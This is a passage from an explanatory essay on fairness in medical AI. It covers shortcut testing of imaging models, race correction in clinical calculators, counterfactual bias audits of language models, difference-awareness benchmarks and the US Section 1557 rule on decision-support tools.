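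Glocker and colleagues repeated the test with several networks on two collections of chest X-rays. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random member of a racial group than to a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect recognition. The table gives the results for CheXpert, one of the two collections.

| Training of the network before the test | AUC for recognising Black patients |
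|---|---|
| Disease, on X-rays of all patients | 0.78 |
| Disease, on X-rays of White patients only | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.78 |
| None (random settings) | 0.67 |

A network that had never seen an X-ray did as well on this test as the one trained on disease. A negative result would therefore rule out that a model uses race, but a positive result proves very little. Glocker and colleagues compare it to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity. They also trained a network to recognise race, sex and disease together. Its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the disease model's, while its disease detection was about the same, which suggests that the ordinary disease models encoded race much less strongly than they could have.

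To find out why such models make different errors in different groups, Glocker and colleagues rebuilt their test sets so that the racial groups matched in age and in how common each disease was. In one dataset, the differences in false alarms for "no finding" disappeared, so the mix of patients had probably caused them. But the models still detected pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) less often in Black patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the models used race, but they could not rule it out. They also warned that if doctors had systematically misdiagnosed one group, rebuilding the test set would not correct the labels.

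### What it costs to remove the group

Without waiting for proof, some developers try to train models whose features contain no information about the patient's group. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing this information is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

If nobody can use the features to tell the groups apart, the features have the same distribution in each group. The diagnoses depend only on the features, so the model must also diagnose the disease equally often in each group. That would be absurd for breast cancer, which is far more common in women than in men. In the invented example, where 5% of Group A and 15% of Group B are ill, suppose the model labels a share *r* of each group "ill". Its error rate is at least |*r* − 0.05| in Group A and at least |*r*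 − 0.15| in Group B. For any *r*, the two error rates add up to at least 10 percentage points, even if the original images would have allowed a perfect diagnosis.

A weaker requirement avoids this problem by comparing ill people only with ill people and well people only with well people. But it causes another problem when the illness is more severe in one group. Suppose that members of Group B usually reach hospital later, with more advanced disease, so the model should on average be more certain that they are ill. To make the ill members of both groups look alike, the model has to give the same features to patients with different degrees of illness, depending on their group. The requirement then makes the model treat the groups differently, which developers may have adopted it to prevent. It also makes the average score for ill people the same in both groups, and does the same for well people.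 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that this is incompatible with calibration by group in almost all cases.

Petersen and colleagues also consider requiring that a model's answer stay the same if only the patient's sex were different. An auditor can change one word in a written case description, but nobody can say exactly what a man's chest X-ray would look like if he were a woman and everything else were equal. Sex affects an image through body size, hormones and disease, and the auditor would have to decide which of these to hold fixed.

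However, removing some of the information about race can have little effect on diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* tested cropping X-rays to a box around the lungs. On images from a hospital not used for training, cropping lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 and the AUC for diagnosis only from 0.742 to 0.738. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696. Cropping is at best a partial remedy, because it made no difference to how well race could be recognised on images from the training hospital.

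### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Researchers can test whether a model uses a trait by changing how much of the trait it encodes and seeing what else changes. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) did this with age and pleural effusion.

1. They gave the network two final layers, one to detect effusion and one to predict the patient's age.
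2. During training, they multiplied the corrections coming from the age layer by a chosen number. A positive number pushed the network to encode age more strongly, and a negative number pushed it to discard age. With 25 such numbers and five repeats of each, they had 125 models.
3. They froze each model and measured how well a new layer could predict age from its features. A network trained only to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, while guessing the average age for everyone was wrong by 13.6 years. The models covered most of the range between these figures.
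4. They measured unfairness as the degree to which a model's detection rate and false alarm rate changed with the patient's age.
5. They calculated the correlation between the strength of age encoding and unfairness. A clear positive correlation would indicate a shortcut.

Patients with effusion in the original data were about three years older than patients without it, and the correlation was weak, at 0.22. The researchers dropped some of the older healthy patients and some of the younger ill ones until the gap was 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, the correlation disappeared. Detection was about as good in the balanced data as in the original, with an AUC of 0.88 in both.

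This experiment also gives the best evidence that encoding and use are separate. Brown and colleagues selected models that encoded age equally strongly, with errors of about nine years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of patients' age in the models trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on the biased data.

In the same test for enlarged hearts, unfairness between Black and White patients rose as models encoded race more strongly. Some of the altered models were fairer than the original and detected the condition equally well, so the extra racial information had not improved the original's performance. A skin model encoded age strongly and missed acne more often in older patients, who rarely have it, but varying the encoding did not significantly change the unfairness. The unfairness may have another cause, such as too few pictures of acne on older skin, and making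 the model discard age would probably not fix it.

Brown and colleagues had to redefine "shortcut" to make their test work. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to decide what is considerable. Someone who holds that the difference must come from the disease can't accept this definition, because it excludes cues such as the chest drain, which greatly improve performance on the records at hand. The measure of unfairness is also open to dispute, since error rates can differ between groups even when every estimate of risk is right. Shortcut testing can help a developer reduce unequal errors by showing whether they depend on the model's encoding of age, but it doesn't show whether age entered the model through the disease.

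### Removing age and sex from matched patients

Sharma addresses that question more directly. Removing age and sex from the features of six models made disease detection worse. This can mean either that the models used age and sex as shortcuts or that the disease resembles ageing, which Sharma calls an overlap. Glaucoma and ageing, for example, both alter the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

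The two explanations predict different results when ill and healthy patients are matched for age and sex. Age and sex then no longer help predict who is ill, so a model can't gain from using them as shortcuts. An overlap remains after matching, because it lies in the appearance of the disease.

1. Take each image's list of features, *x*, and train a simple classifier to detect the disease from it.
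2. Subtract the average features of people under 60 from the average features of people aged 60 or over. The result is a direction, and moving an image's features along it makes the image look older to the model. Find a direction for sex in the same way.
3. Remove both directions from every image. If *a* and *s* are the directions, scaled to length 1 and adjusted to be at right angles, the new features are *x* − (*x*·*a*)*a* − (*x*·*s*)*s*.
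4. Train the classifier again. The cost of removal is Δ = AUC after removal − AUC before removal, which is negative if removal does harm. AUC is now the chance that the classifier scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one.
5. Pair each ill patient with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on these pairs to get the matched cost, Δ*ₘ*.
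6. Give every patient the age and sex of another patient chosen at random, and repeat the removal with these false labels. Do this 20 times and average the costs.
7. Subtract that average from the matched cost: *E* = Δ*ₘ* − average shuffled cost.

The shuffled labels are a control, because removing any two directions from the features may discard something useful. Without the control, this loss would look like an overlap. One model of enlarged hearts, for example, lost 0.0096 after matching on age alone. Removing shuffled ages and sexes produced a loss of 0.0016, so *E* was −0.0096 − (−0.0016) = −0.0080. Sharma repeated the whole procedure with 20 random pairings, because a single pairing might give a misleading result by chance.

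Three of the models work on photographs of the retina and three on chest X-rays. Each was tested on two tasks, and the table gives the largest loss among the three models for each task.

| Task | Matched pairs | Loss of AUC before matching | Loss beyond the control, matched on age | Loss beyond the control, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K photographs | 316 | 0.022 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
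| Glaucoma, PAPILA photographs | 79 | 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Enlarged heart, X-rays | about 1,500 | 0.026 | 0.008 | under 0.001 |
| Pleural effusion, X-rays | about 3,000 | 0.022 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |

PAPILA is a small collection in which the healthy people are younger than the patients. Removing age and sex reduced the performance of its three models by 0.032, 0.057 and 0.090, but none of that loss was detectable in the 79 pairs matched on age. The models could still identify glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.80, so they had learned something about the disease as well as the shortcut. Matching on age alone would have been misleading for ODIR-5K and enlarged hearts, because it left small losses that looked like signs of disease but disappeared once Sharma also matched the patients by sex.

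The shortcut makes a healthy older person more likely to get a false alarm. Among healthy people's eyes in PAPILA, those with the ten highest glaucoma scores came from people about 15 years older than the people whose eyes had the ten lowest. The cup-to-disc ratio, which doctors use as a sign of glaucoma, was similar in both sets. Further training on the PAPILA images left one model's AUC almost unchanged but raised the correlation between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, a change that a developer who watched only the AUC would have missed.

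A model doesn't have to rely on age to detect a disease that is related to age. Cataract is so closely tied to age that age and sex alone predict it in ODIR-5K with an AUC of 0.73. The models reached about 0.97 on all patients and about 0.96 on pairs matched by age, where knowing a patient's age didn't help. Cataract visibly clouds the lens, so a model has little to gain from using age.

### Checking the test with planted answers

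Sharma also ran the test on data with known answers. To imitate a stronger shortcut, he selected younger healthy patients until the age gap in the glaucoma data grew from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For one model, this raised the loss before matching from 0.030 to 0.058. Matching removed the effect of the age gap he had added, since the loss beyond the control in matched patients only went from 0.006 to 0.005.

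He then introduced an overlap by shifting the features of ill patients along the age direction, so that the disease itself made them look older. In the X-rays, the loss exceeded the control's by 0.010 with a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, and by 0.024 with a shift of half a standard deviation. In the retinal photographs, the same shifts produced differences of only 0.004 and 0.007.

The test cannot reliably detect small overlaps, because it can raise false alarms of a similar size. When Sharma planted a pure age shortcut, the test wrongly reported an overlap in three of six trials with one model, with losses of up to 0.005. He therefore treats losses of 0.005 or less as too small to interpret. By that standard, the test would have missed the smaller of the two overlaps planted in the retinal photographs. The test also tends to underestimate overlaps, because the classifier can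 use related features to rebuild much of what was removed.

The results for enlarged hearts are therefore stronger evidence than those for glaucoma. With about 1,500 pairs of X-rays, the test could have detected a fairly small overlap, and it found none. The retinal data had only 79 pairs, so the test would have missed an overlap of that size, and there were too few pairs to match by sex as well. The glaucoma results are too weak to rule out an overlap between glaucoma and ageing in these models.

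Achara and colleagues locate the cue in the image, which neither Sharma's test nor shortcut testing does. They compare three models: the one under examination, one trained on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex. They rank the regions of the image by their importance to each model. A region is suspect if it moves the examined model's ranking away from the balanced model's and towards the sex predictor's. Dimming the suspect regions improved accuracy for the worst-served group. The method works best for a cue that sits in one place, but the signs of race in an X-ray are spread over the whole image.

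### A base rate can look like a shortcut

Matching removes every association between age and illness from the data, including real ones. Glaucoma, for example, is more common in older people. If a model raised its estimate for a 75-year-old by exactly the right amount, the adjustment would still count as a shortcut under Sharma's test, because its benefit would disappear among matched patients. An ophthalmologist's use of the patient's age would count as a shortcut too.

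In the invented example, a model that multiplies the odds for Group B because of the group's base rate would fail the test whether 15% of the group were really ill or clinicians had overdiagnosed them. The test separates what the model learned about how the disease looks from what it learned about how common the disease is. Someone still has to check whether the learned frequencies hold for the patients the model will serve. In PAPILA they probably don't, since the age gap comes from the choice of healthy volunteers.

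An error in the labels can also look like a biological difference. Suppose clinicians diagnose depression too readily in women who describe their troubles in emotional language. Among women of the same age, those with a recorded diagnosis will then use more emotional language than those without one. If the direction removed for sex includes emotional language, the model will become worse at predicting the diagnosis, even in matched patients, and the test will show an overlap. The connection between the language and the label would be real, but clinicians would have created it. Both tests rely on the labels being correct, which is reasonable to assume for cataract but doubtful for most of psychiatry.

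### Knowledge without a known mechanism

One objection to the causal view is that doctors often manage without knowing causes. They used aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and psychiatrists prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without an agreed account of how it works. If expertise required knowing the mechanism, neither practice would count as expertise. Manski makes the same point about prediction, which he thinks requires only a stable association.

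The causal view can survive this objection if it requires less understanding of the cause. Randomised trials of lithium show that the drug, rather than the kind of patient who receives it, causes the difference in outcomes, even though nobody can fully explain how. Emerick and Hildebrand ask for enough understanding to know when a pattern will continue, which may be much less than a complete mechanism.

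Nobody can assign age or race at random, so researchers compare places instead. A difference that persists across many hospitals is more likely to come from the disease, but only if the hospitals vary in whatever else might explain it. If psychiatrists across the United States overdiagnose schizophrenia in Black patients, a model that has learned this pattern will pass a test in fifty American hospitals.

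A difference can also have a real cause that is only local. If lead in one town's water pipes harms the children who live there, a model that predicts a higher risk for them because of their postcode is right about them but useless anywhere else. The causal view requires a difference to come from the disease and to hold elsewhere, and this one meets the first requirement but fails the second. Munton's version handles the case best, because a person who knows about the pipes also knows where the prediction stops applying.

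### Traits that bundle several causes

Race is a hard case for this view because it predicts illness through several routes. It is loosely associated with ancestry, and so with some inherited variants. It is also associated with exposures such as polluted air, bad housing and discrimination, and with the care people receive, including how carefully their symptoms are recorded. A model that learns one adjustment for race combines these influences in the proportions found in its training data. Those proportions differ between countries and change over time.

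Malinowska and Serpico (2023), in *Epistemological Pitfalls in the Proxy Theory of Race*, focus on genetics. They accept that the popular arguments against a genetic basis for race don't rule out using it as a practical stand-in for genetic variation. But they argue on other grounds that racial and ethnic categories are unlikely to yield meaningful insights into medical genetics, and they reject using them to sort patients by disease risk. That rejection is too broad if race also predicts risk for reasons that aren't genetic. Zink and colleagues' colorectal cancer model, for instance, used race partly to correct for recorded family histories that were less informative for Black patients.

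Brown and colleagues suggest that any use of a socially constructed trait in diagnosis is likely to be a shortcut. Emerick and Hildebrand give a reason to doubt this. They think we can soundly predict that economic differences between racial groups will continue if nobody acts, because we know what keeps them going. On their account, a social cause can support a prediction if whoever makes the prediction understands the cause and checks that it is still at work.

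Developers therefore have reason to measure the components separately where possible. Race adds less to a model that already includes a genetic test result, an address and a full family history, and users who move the model to a new setting can see which part no longer applies. Where those measurements are missing, following the strict causal view would mean dropping the adjustment for race, and some patients would miss a screening test they needed. It seems better to keep an adjustment that demonstrably helps them and to record the conditions it depends on. A clinic that starts taking complete family histories from everyone should then drop the colorectal adjustment.

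Even when the conditions for an adjustment are known, making it can change them. Emerick and Hildebrand point out that people react to being classified, and some policies reinforce the circumstances that produced the data used to justify them. A psychiatric service that expects more psychosis in one group may examine its members more closely and diagnose more of them. The next model will then learn a higher rate from the new records and look better calibrated than the last one.

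## The view that patients with the same findings must get the same answer

People who put equal treatment first object when a model uses a difference between groups to give different answers to two patients with the same findings, even if they accept that the difference is real and well understood.

In the invented example, if 15% of Group B really are ill, 340 people across the two groups score positive and 160 of them are ill. A model that ignores the group therefore gives everyone with a positive result a 47% chance of illness. The correct figures are 30% in Group A and 59% in Group B, so the model overstates the risk by 17 percentage points in Group A and understates it by 12 in Group B.

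Hardly anyone applies the view to every trait. Most supporters count age as one of the findings, and usually sex too, at least where the organs differ. They could argue that race needs separate treatment because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age but not every race, so a rule that distinguishes between ages can still treat people alike over their lifetimes. Race is also harder to record correctly than a date of birth, because the entry may depend on who filled in the form.

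### The campaign against race correction

Medical students began the US campaign to take race out of clinical equations, and it grew quickly after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) cites a count of at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020), the campaign's best-known text, Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones argue that race is a social category and an unreliable guide to genetic differences, and that many adjustments for race may direct care towards White patients. One heart failure score, for example, adds three points to the risk of every patient who is not Black. A Black patient with the same findings looks less likely to die, and so may be less likely to see a specialist.

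Another example is a calculator that estimates whether a woman who has had a caesarean can give birth vaginally next time. It predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women, which could discourage them from trying. The research behind it had also linked success to marital status and type of insurance, but the developers left those out and kept race. Someone who cared only about accuracy would have considered all three, so the developers can't say the data alone made them single out race.

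The article prompted Richard Neal, then chair of the House of Representatives' tax-writing committee, to ask medical societies to account for their use of race, according to Robeznieks in *Why clinical algorithms fall short on race*.

Manski has already answered the point about social categories, since a trait doesn't have to be biological to predict illness. The argument about the direction of care is stronger, but it applies only to some calculators. The race-aware diabetes model, for instance, sends more Asian patients for a useful test. Vyas and colleagues want developers to ask whether the evidence for an adjustment is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism explains it, and whether it would reduce or increase inequality. They don't call for removing race everywhere. Some adjustments could meet all three criteria, so excluding race in every case needs a further argument.

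### Which calculators dropped race

Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that by May 2026, medical societies had removed race from equations for kidney function, lung function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a caesarean. Two societies had refused to do the same.

| Calculator | Effect of the race adjustment | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | Made Black patients' kidneys look healthier | Race removed |
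| Vaginal birth after caesarean | Lowered the predicted chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | Race removed |
| Cardiovascular risk | Used separate equations for Black and White patients | Race removed |
| Thoracic surgery | Raised Black patients' estimated risk of dying | Race kept |
| Osteoporotic fracture | Lowered the estimated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian women | Race kept |

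The kidney equation uses the level of creatinine, a by-product of muscle breakdown, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used version from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better kidney function on average at the same creatinine level. In the United States, patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate falls to 20. A White patient with an estimate of 18 qualified, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level did not, because the multiplier raised the estimate to 20.9 (18 × 1.159).

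LaShyra Nolen, the doctor who wrote the Undark opinion piece, says that removing the multiplier has given Black patients earlier and fairer access to transplants. At Stanford's hospitals, however, the change had little effect on referrals and visits to kidney specialists. Both accounts could be right, because the transplant list has a fixed cut-off that a new estimate can move a patient across at once, while a referral also depends on the doctor's judgement. Nolen also recommends estimating kidney function from cystatin C, a protein that varies less with muscle mass than creatinine does, so doctors who measure it have less reason to guess muscle mass from race.

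In March 2026, US heart associations replaced their old risk calculator with PREVENT, a set of equations that leaves out race. Nolen writes that the science seems to have become more accurate once race was removed, but PREVENT differs from the old calculator in many other ways. Its developers used data on 6 million people, while the old calculator relied on studies that enrolled patients between 1968 and 1990. They also added kidney health and postcode as predictors. The comparison therefore can't show that removing race improved accuracy, although it does suggest that a calculator without race can work well with good enough data. Because postcodes are associated with race in the United States, PREVENT can still give different average results to Black and White patients with the same medical findings.

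The societies that kept race said that removing it would make their calculators disproportionately less accurate, which would be unfair to underserved patients. Vyas and colleagues had criticised both kinds of calculator because a higher estimated risk of death could steer Black patients away from surgery, and a lower estimated risk of fracture could leave women untreated. Both sides want to protect the same patients. The societies have a fairly strong case, because deaths and broken hips depend much less on a clinician's opinion than most diagnoses do. Their case would be weaker if Black patients died more often because they had surgery in worse hospitals, since the estimate would then be too high for a Black patient at a good hospital.

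Adibi and Sadatsafavi also examined seven reports in which medical societies reconsidered race in their equations. None cited any research on algorithmic fairness, including Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that common standards of fairness conflict. Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that clinical research has wasted effort as a result.

### Judging people by group statistics

One moral argument for equal treatment is that people deserve to be judged as individuals, not by statistics about their group. It applies even to adjustments that are accurate and help patients on average.

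The philosopher Tamar Gendler describes the difficulty in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011). In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, hosted a dinner at his club in Washington. A woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Few of the club's members were Black and many of its staff were, so her guess matched the base rates. Gendler argues that people in an unequal society must either ignore such base rates, and so give up relevant information, or learn them and tend to treat individuals as this woman treated Franklin.

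Rima Basu rejects the dilemma in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019). She argues that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, even if we never act on it, and that a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong someone, a view called moral encroachment. If a probability of 80% is usually enough to justify a harmless belief, a belief that demeans someone might need 99%. On this account the woman's belief was unjustified as well as insulting, so she didn't have to choose between being rational and being fair.

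This argument is hard to apply to diagnosis because clinical models produce probabilities. A doctor can act on a 59% chance of illness without believing that the patient is ill, and raising the standard for belief doesn't change the 59%. In *Moral Encroachment* (2018), Sarah Moss extends the idea to probabilities and argues that we should sometimes keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics. For a doctor, this would often mean ordering another test before acting, which is good practice anyway.

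Doctors can also harm patients by ignoring group evidence. The woman at the club would have lost nothing by looking for someone in uniform, since all the attendants wore one. But a doctor who disregards a patient's higher risk of diabetes may leave the disease untreated for years. If moral stakes raise the standard of evidence, they should also raise it for ruling out an illness.

Finally, most diagnoses don't demean anyone. Telling an Asian patient that she has a 2% risk of diabetes doesn't demean her the way mistaking a guest for a servant demeans the guest. Moral encroachment is more convincing when the judgement carries a stigma, such as the judgement that a patient is delusional, dangerous or lying to get drugs. Many such judgements are psychiatric, and a wrong one can stay on a patient's record for life.

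### Deleting race from an AI model

In a simple calculator, anyone can find the number that adjusts for race and remove it. Clinical AI is more difficult. Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026), in *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, analyse four ways in which race correction enters such models:

- The inputs include measurements that someone has already corrected for race.
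- Race itself is an input.
- The model infers race from other inputs.
- Developers have built a separate model for each race.

They find that the obvious remedy fails in all four cases, often because the effects of past corrections remain in the data.

A hospital's old kidney results may contain the 20.9 from the earlier example, and a model trained on them will learn from the race-corrected figure even if race is not an input. The developers could recalculate every estimate without the multiplier, but the model's labels might still reflect the old correction. For example, a model meant to predict whether a patient needs a kidney specialist might use as its label whether a doctor referred the patient to one, and the doctors made those decisions after seeing the corrected figures.

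Merging separate models also has a drawback, because if one group supplies only 5% of the patients, training will mostly fit the merged model to everyone else.

Deleting the group from a model's inputs can also spread an error to more people. In the version of the invented example in which clinicians overdiagnosed Group B, a model that uses the group gives patients with the same findings the correct 30% in Group A, but 59% instead of 30% in Group B. If its developers delete the group and no other input reveals it, the model uses the average recorded base rate of 10% and gives all these patients 47%, which is wrong for both groups. The error falls from 29 percentage points to 17 in Group B, but rises from zero to 17 in Group A.

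### Counterfactual audits

Language models are easy to test for equal treatment because they can diagnose from a written description. In a counterfactual audit, the auditor writes several versions of a case that differ only in the patient's stated group, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Economists earlier used the same method to test employers, sending out identical job applications under different names.

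Different answers for patients with the same findings can be correct. Lupus is about nine times as common in women as in men, so a doctor should suspect it more readily in a woman with joint pain and a rash than in a man with the same symptoms. Sickle cell disease is also much more common in people whose ancestors came from certain parts of the world.

The answer may also have changed by chance. Language models generate text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Suppose a model answers a question one way 88.5% of the time and another way 11.5% of the time. Two runs will then disagree about 20% of the time (2 × 0.885 × 0.115). Auditors call this rate the noise floor, and they need to measure it before they can attribute changes to the patient's group.

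Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six language models on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. They added a sentence before each question describing the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and compared the model's answer with the one it gave without that sentence. The answer changed in 1,097 of the 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). This figure is uncertain because the rates they list for the individual models run from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. That average should equal the overall rate, since each model had the same number of comparisons, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

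They also don't report how often the models changed their answers when given the same prompt again, and they used a fairly high temperature of 0.7. Other researchers have found that clinical language models change their decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases when asked the same question twice. Those were different tasks, but randomness could plausibly explain a large part of the 20.3%.

The added sentence caused another problem, because it often gave the patient's age as 45 regardless of the case. One question, about a young woman with double vision, began by saying that a 45-year-old White man "presents with a 25-year-old woman". Without the added sentence, Google's medical model MedGemma treated the patient's youth as evidence of nerve damage of the kind that multiple sclerosis causes. With it, the model changed its answer for all three descriptions of a woman and for one of the three descriptions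 of a man. In two of those four cases, its explanation favoured a tumour. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women, so the disease itself doesn't explain why the model moved away from its original answer more often for women. The conflicting details may simply have made its answers erratic.

Exam questions have official answers, so Purkayastha and colleagues could have checked how many changes turned a right answer into a wrong one, but they counted only the changes. Their 20.3% figure shows that these models are unstable, but not that they are biased.

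### Sex and the list of possible diagnoses

For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases from 44 specialties in which the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnostic process. Four models each listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of every case, ten times per version. The researchers combined each set of ten lists into one. At a temperature of 0.5, the combined male and female lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

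The choice of cases makes a changed answer more suspicious but doesn't prove it wrong. Two patients may need the same first tests even though the less likely explanations for their symptoms differ. For example, lupus could reasonably be fifth on a woman's list of possible diagnoses and not appear on a man's.

Randomness is also a more serious problem here. The researchers compared the lists for men with the lists for women, but never compared two sets of lists for the same sex. The lists had less in common at higher temperatures. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the share of diagnoses on both lists fell from 0.76 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.50 at 1.0. Random variation would have this effect. A second set of ten answers to the male version of each case would have shown how much of the difference came from the patient's sex.

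In another experiment, the models had to choose a patient's sex when the case didn't mention it. All four chose female every time for rheumatology and male every time for cardiology. Tsintsiper and colleagues attribute such results to stereotypes, since no specialty has patients of only one sex. But a model that has to choose, and puts the probability that the patient is a woman at 60%, should always choose female. When the researchers allowed the models to decline, GPT-4o mini always did, and at a temperature of 0.5 the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases.

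### An audit that measured the noise

Young and Matthews (2026) ran a much more careful audit in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* Pain is a good subject for an audit because clinicians in the United States have often given members of racial minorities less pain treatment than White patients, and because for most injuries neither race nor sex is a good reason to rate the same symptoms differently.

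Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six short cases of their own. They also tested most of the configurations on 50 cases written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, with race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Using 58,080 responses, Young and Matthews compared each patient with a White man in the same case.

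None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were demonstrably smaller than a quarter of a point. Changing the patient's identity typically changed an answer only about half a percentage point more often than asking the same question again. Six differences remained significant when each model was analysed separately, and all six favoured Black patients.

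The evidence on opioids is less conclusive. The first part of the study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The models also gave very short answers in a fixed format, so bias might still appear in longer notes.

The study shows how easily an audit can go wrong. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time, so the test could not have found any bias in them. Later, when the patients had names, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than White men's. The researchers had used two names for White men, and almost all of the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. If they had used only that name, they might have reported a bias in favour of minorities.

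Equal treatment is also weak evidence of good care. In the clinician-written cases, two models each treated the groups alike, but one gave the White male patient a high dose of opioids in 6% of its responses and the other did so in 93%. It's hard to believe that both were treating patients well.

Checking answers against real patients' outcomes would help with this. Young and Matthews describe an emergency triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues that did so. It found harmful changes in priority when a case mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but none for race, language or insurance.

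### Fairness tests that reward ignoring groups

Most fairness tests for language models, known as benchmarks, count equal treatment as correct. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 of these benchmarks and found that a model could pass 32 of them by ignoring groups. They argue that a good model should also recognise differences that matter. For example, US law allows compulsory military service for men but not for women, so an answer that treats the two the same is wrong.

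They divide benchmarks by the kind of question they contain. Descriptive questions are about facts, such as which of two religious groups has a stronger claim to asylum because of persecution in a certain country. Normative questions depend on values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit from one group. A third kind of benchmark measures associations, for instance by comparing the jobs a model gives to men and women in a story. These benchmarks usually don't specify whether the story should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the 37 benchmarks were of this third kind.

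The distinction is useful in medicine. Whether Asian patients have more diabetes than White patients of the same age and weight is a factual question, and a model that predicts they don't is mistaken. But deciding whether a clinic should accept more unnecessary tests in one group to miss fewer cases there requires a value judgment, which someone has to make before anyone can mark the model's answer right or wrong.

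Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions. In half of each set, the right answer is one of two groups, and in the other half it is that there is no relevant difference. The table gives invented results for one set.

| Right answer | Model names group 1 | Model names group 2 | Model says "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (1,000 questions) | *A* = 600 | *B* = 50 | *C* = 350 |
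| No difference (1,000 questions) | *D* = 100 | *E* = 100 | *F* = 800 |

Their difference awareness metric is the share of real differences that the model identifies correctly, *A*/(*A* + *B* + *C*), which is 600/1,000 = 0.60 here. Their contextual awareness metric is *A*/(*A* + *D* + *E*), or 600/800 = 0.75, and it falls when the model identifies differences that don't exist.

A model that always outputs "no difference" scores 0 on difference awareness. A model that always selects a group, and selects the right one whenever there is one, scores a perfect 1, but its contextual awareness is only 1,000/2,000 = 0.5, so a developer needs both figures.

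Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias can make difference awareness worse. None of their questions is about diagnosis, so the results don't show how well clinical models distinguish relevant differences from irrelevant ones. But they give developers reason to worry that training a clinical model until it passes the usual fairness tests could teach it to ignore group differences that matter to patients.

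*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models can often recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. In the paper's two-step method, the model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answers the question with that decision in mind. Across ten models and the four sets of value-based questions, this method had the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations, although one of the competing methods gave the model worked examples from the same set of questions.

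Zhang and colleagues left out factual questions because wrong answers to them might come from missing knowledge. This makes their findings less relevant to diagnosis, which requires knowledge of base rates. Asking a model whether groups call for different treatment may also bias it toward answering yes. The second step had problems too, since correcting a model's mistakes in the first step didn't always improve its final answers. Still, if Zhang and colleagues are right, a model can pass a counterfactual audit by defaulting to equal treatment, whether or not the patient's group matters.

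### The US rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools" (45 CFR § 92.210). The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* that the rule covers paper triage flowcharts as well as software.

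Hospitals and other organisations covered by the rule must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. They had until 1 May 2025 to comply.

The rule doesn't forbid tools from using race, so it doesn't require strict equal treatment. The duty to search for risky tools covers only those that take a protected trait as an input, so a hospital could overlook a model that infers race from notes or X-rays, even though the general ban on discrimination still applies to that model.

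In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published in June, lists those parts and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. Section 92.210 is not on the list, so hospitals still have to follow it.

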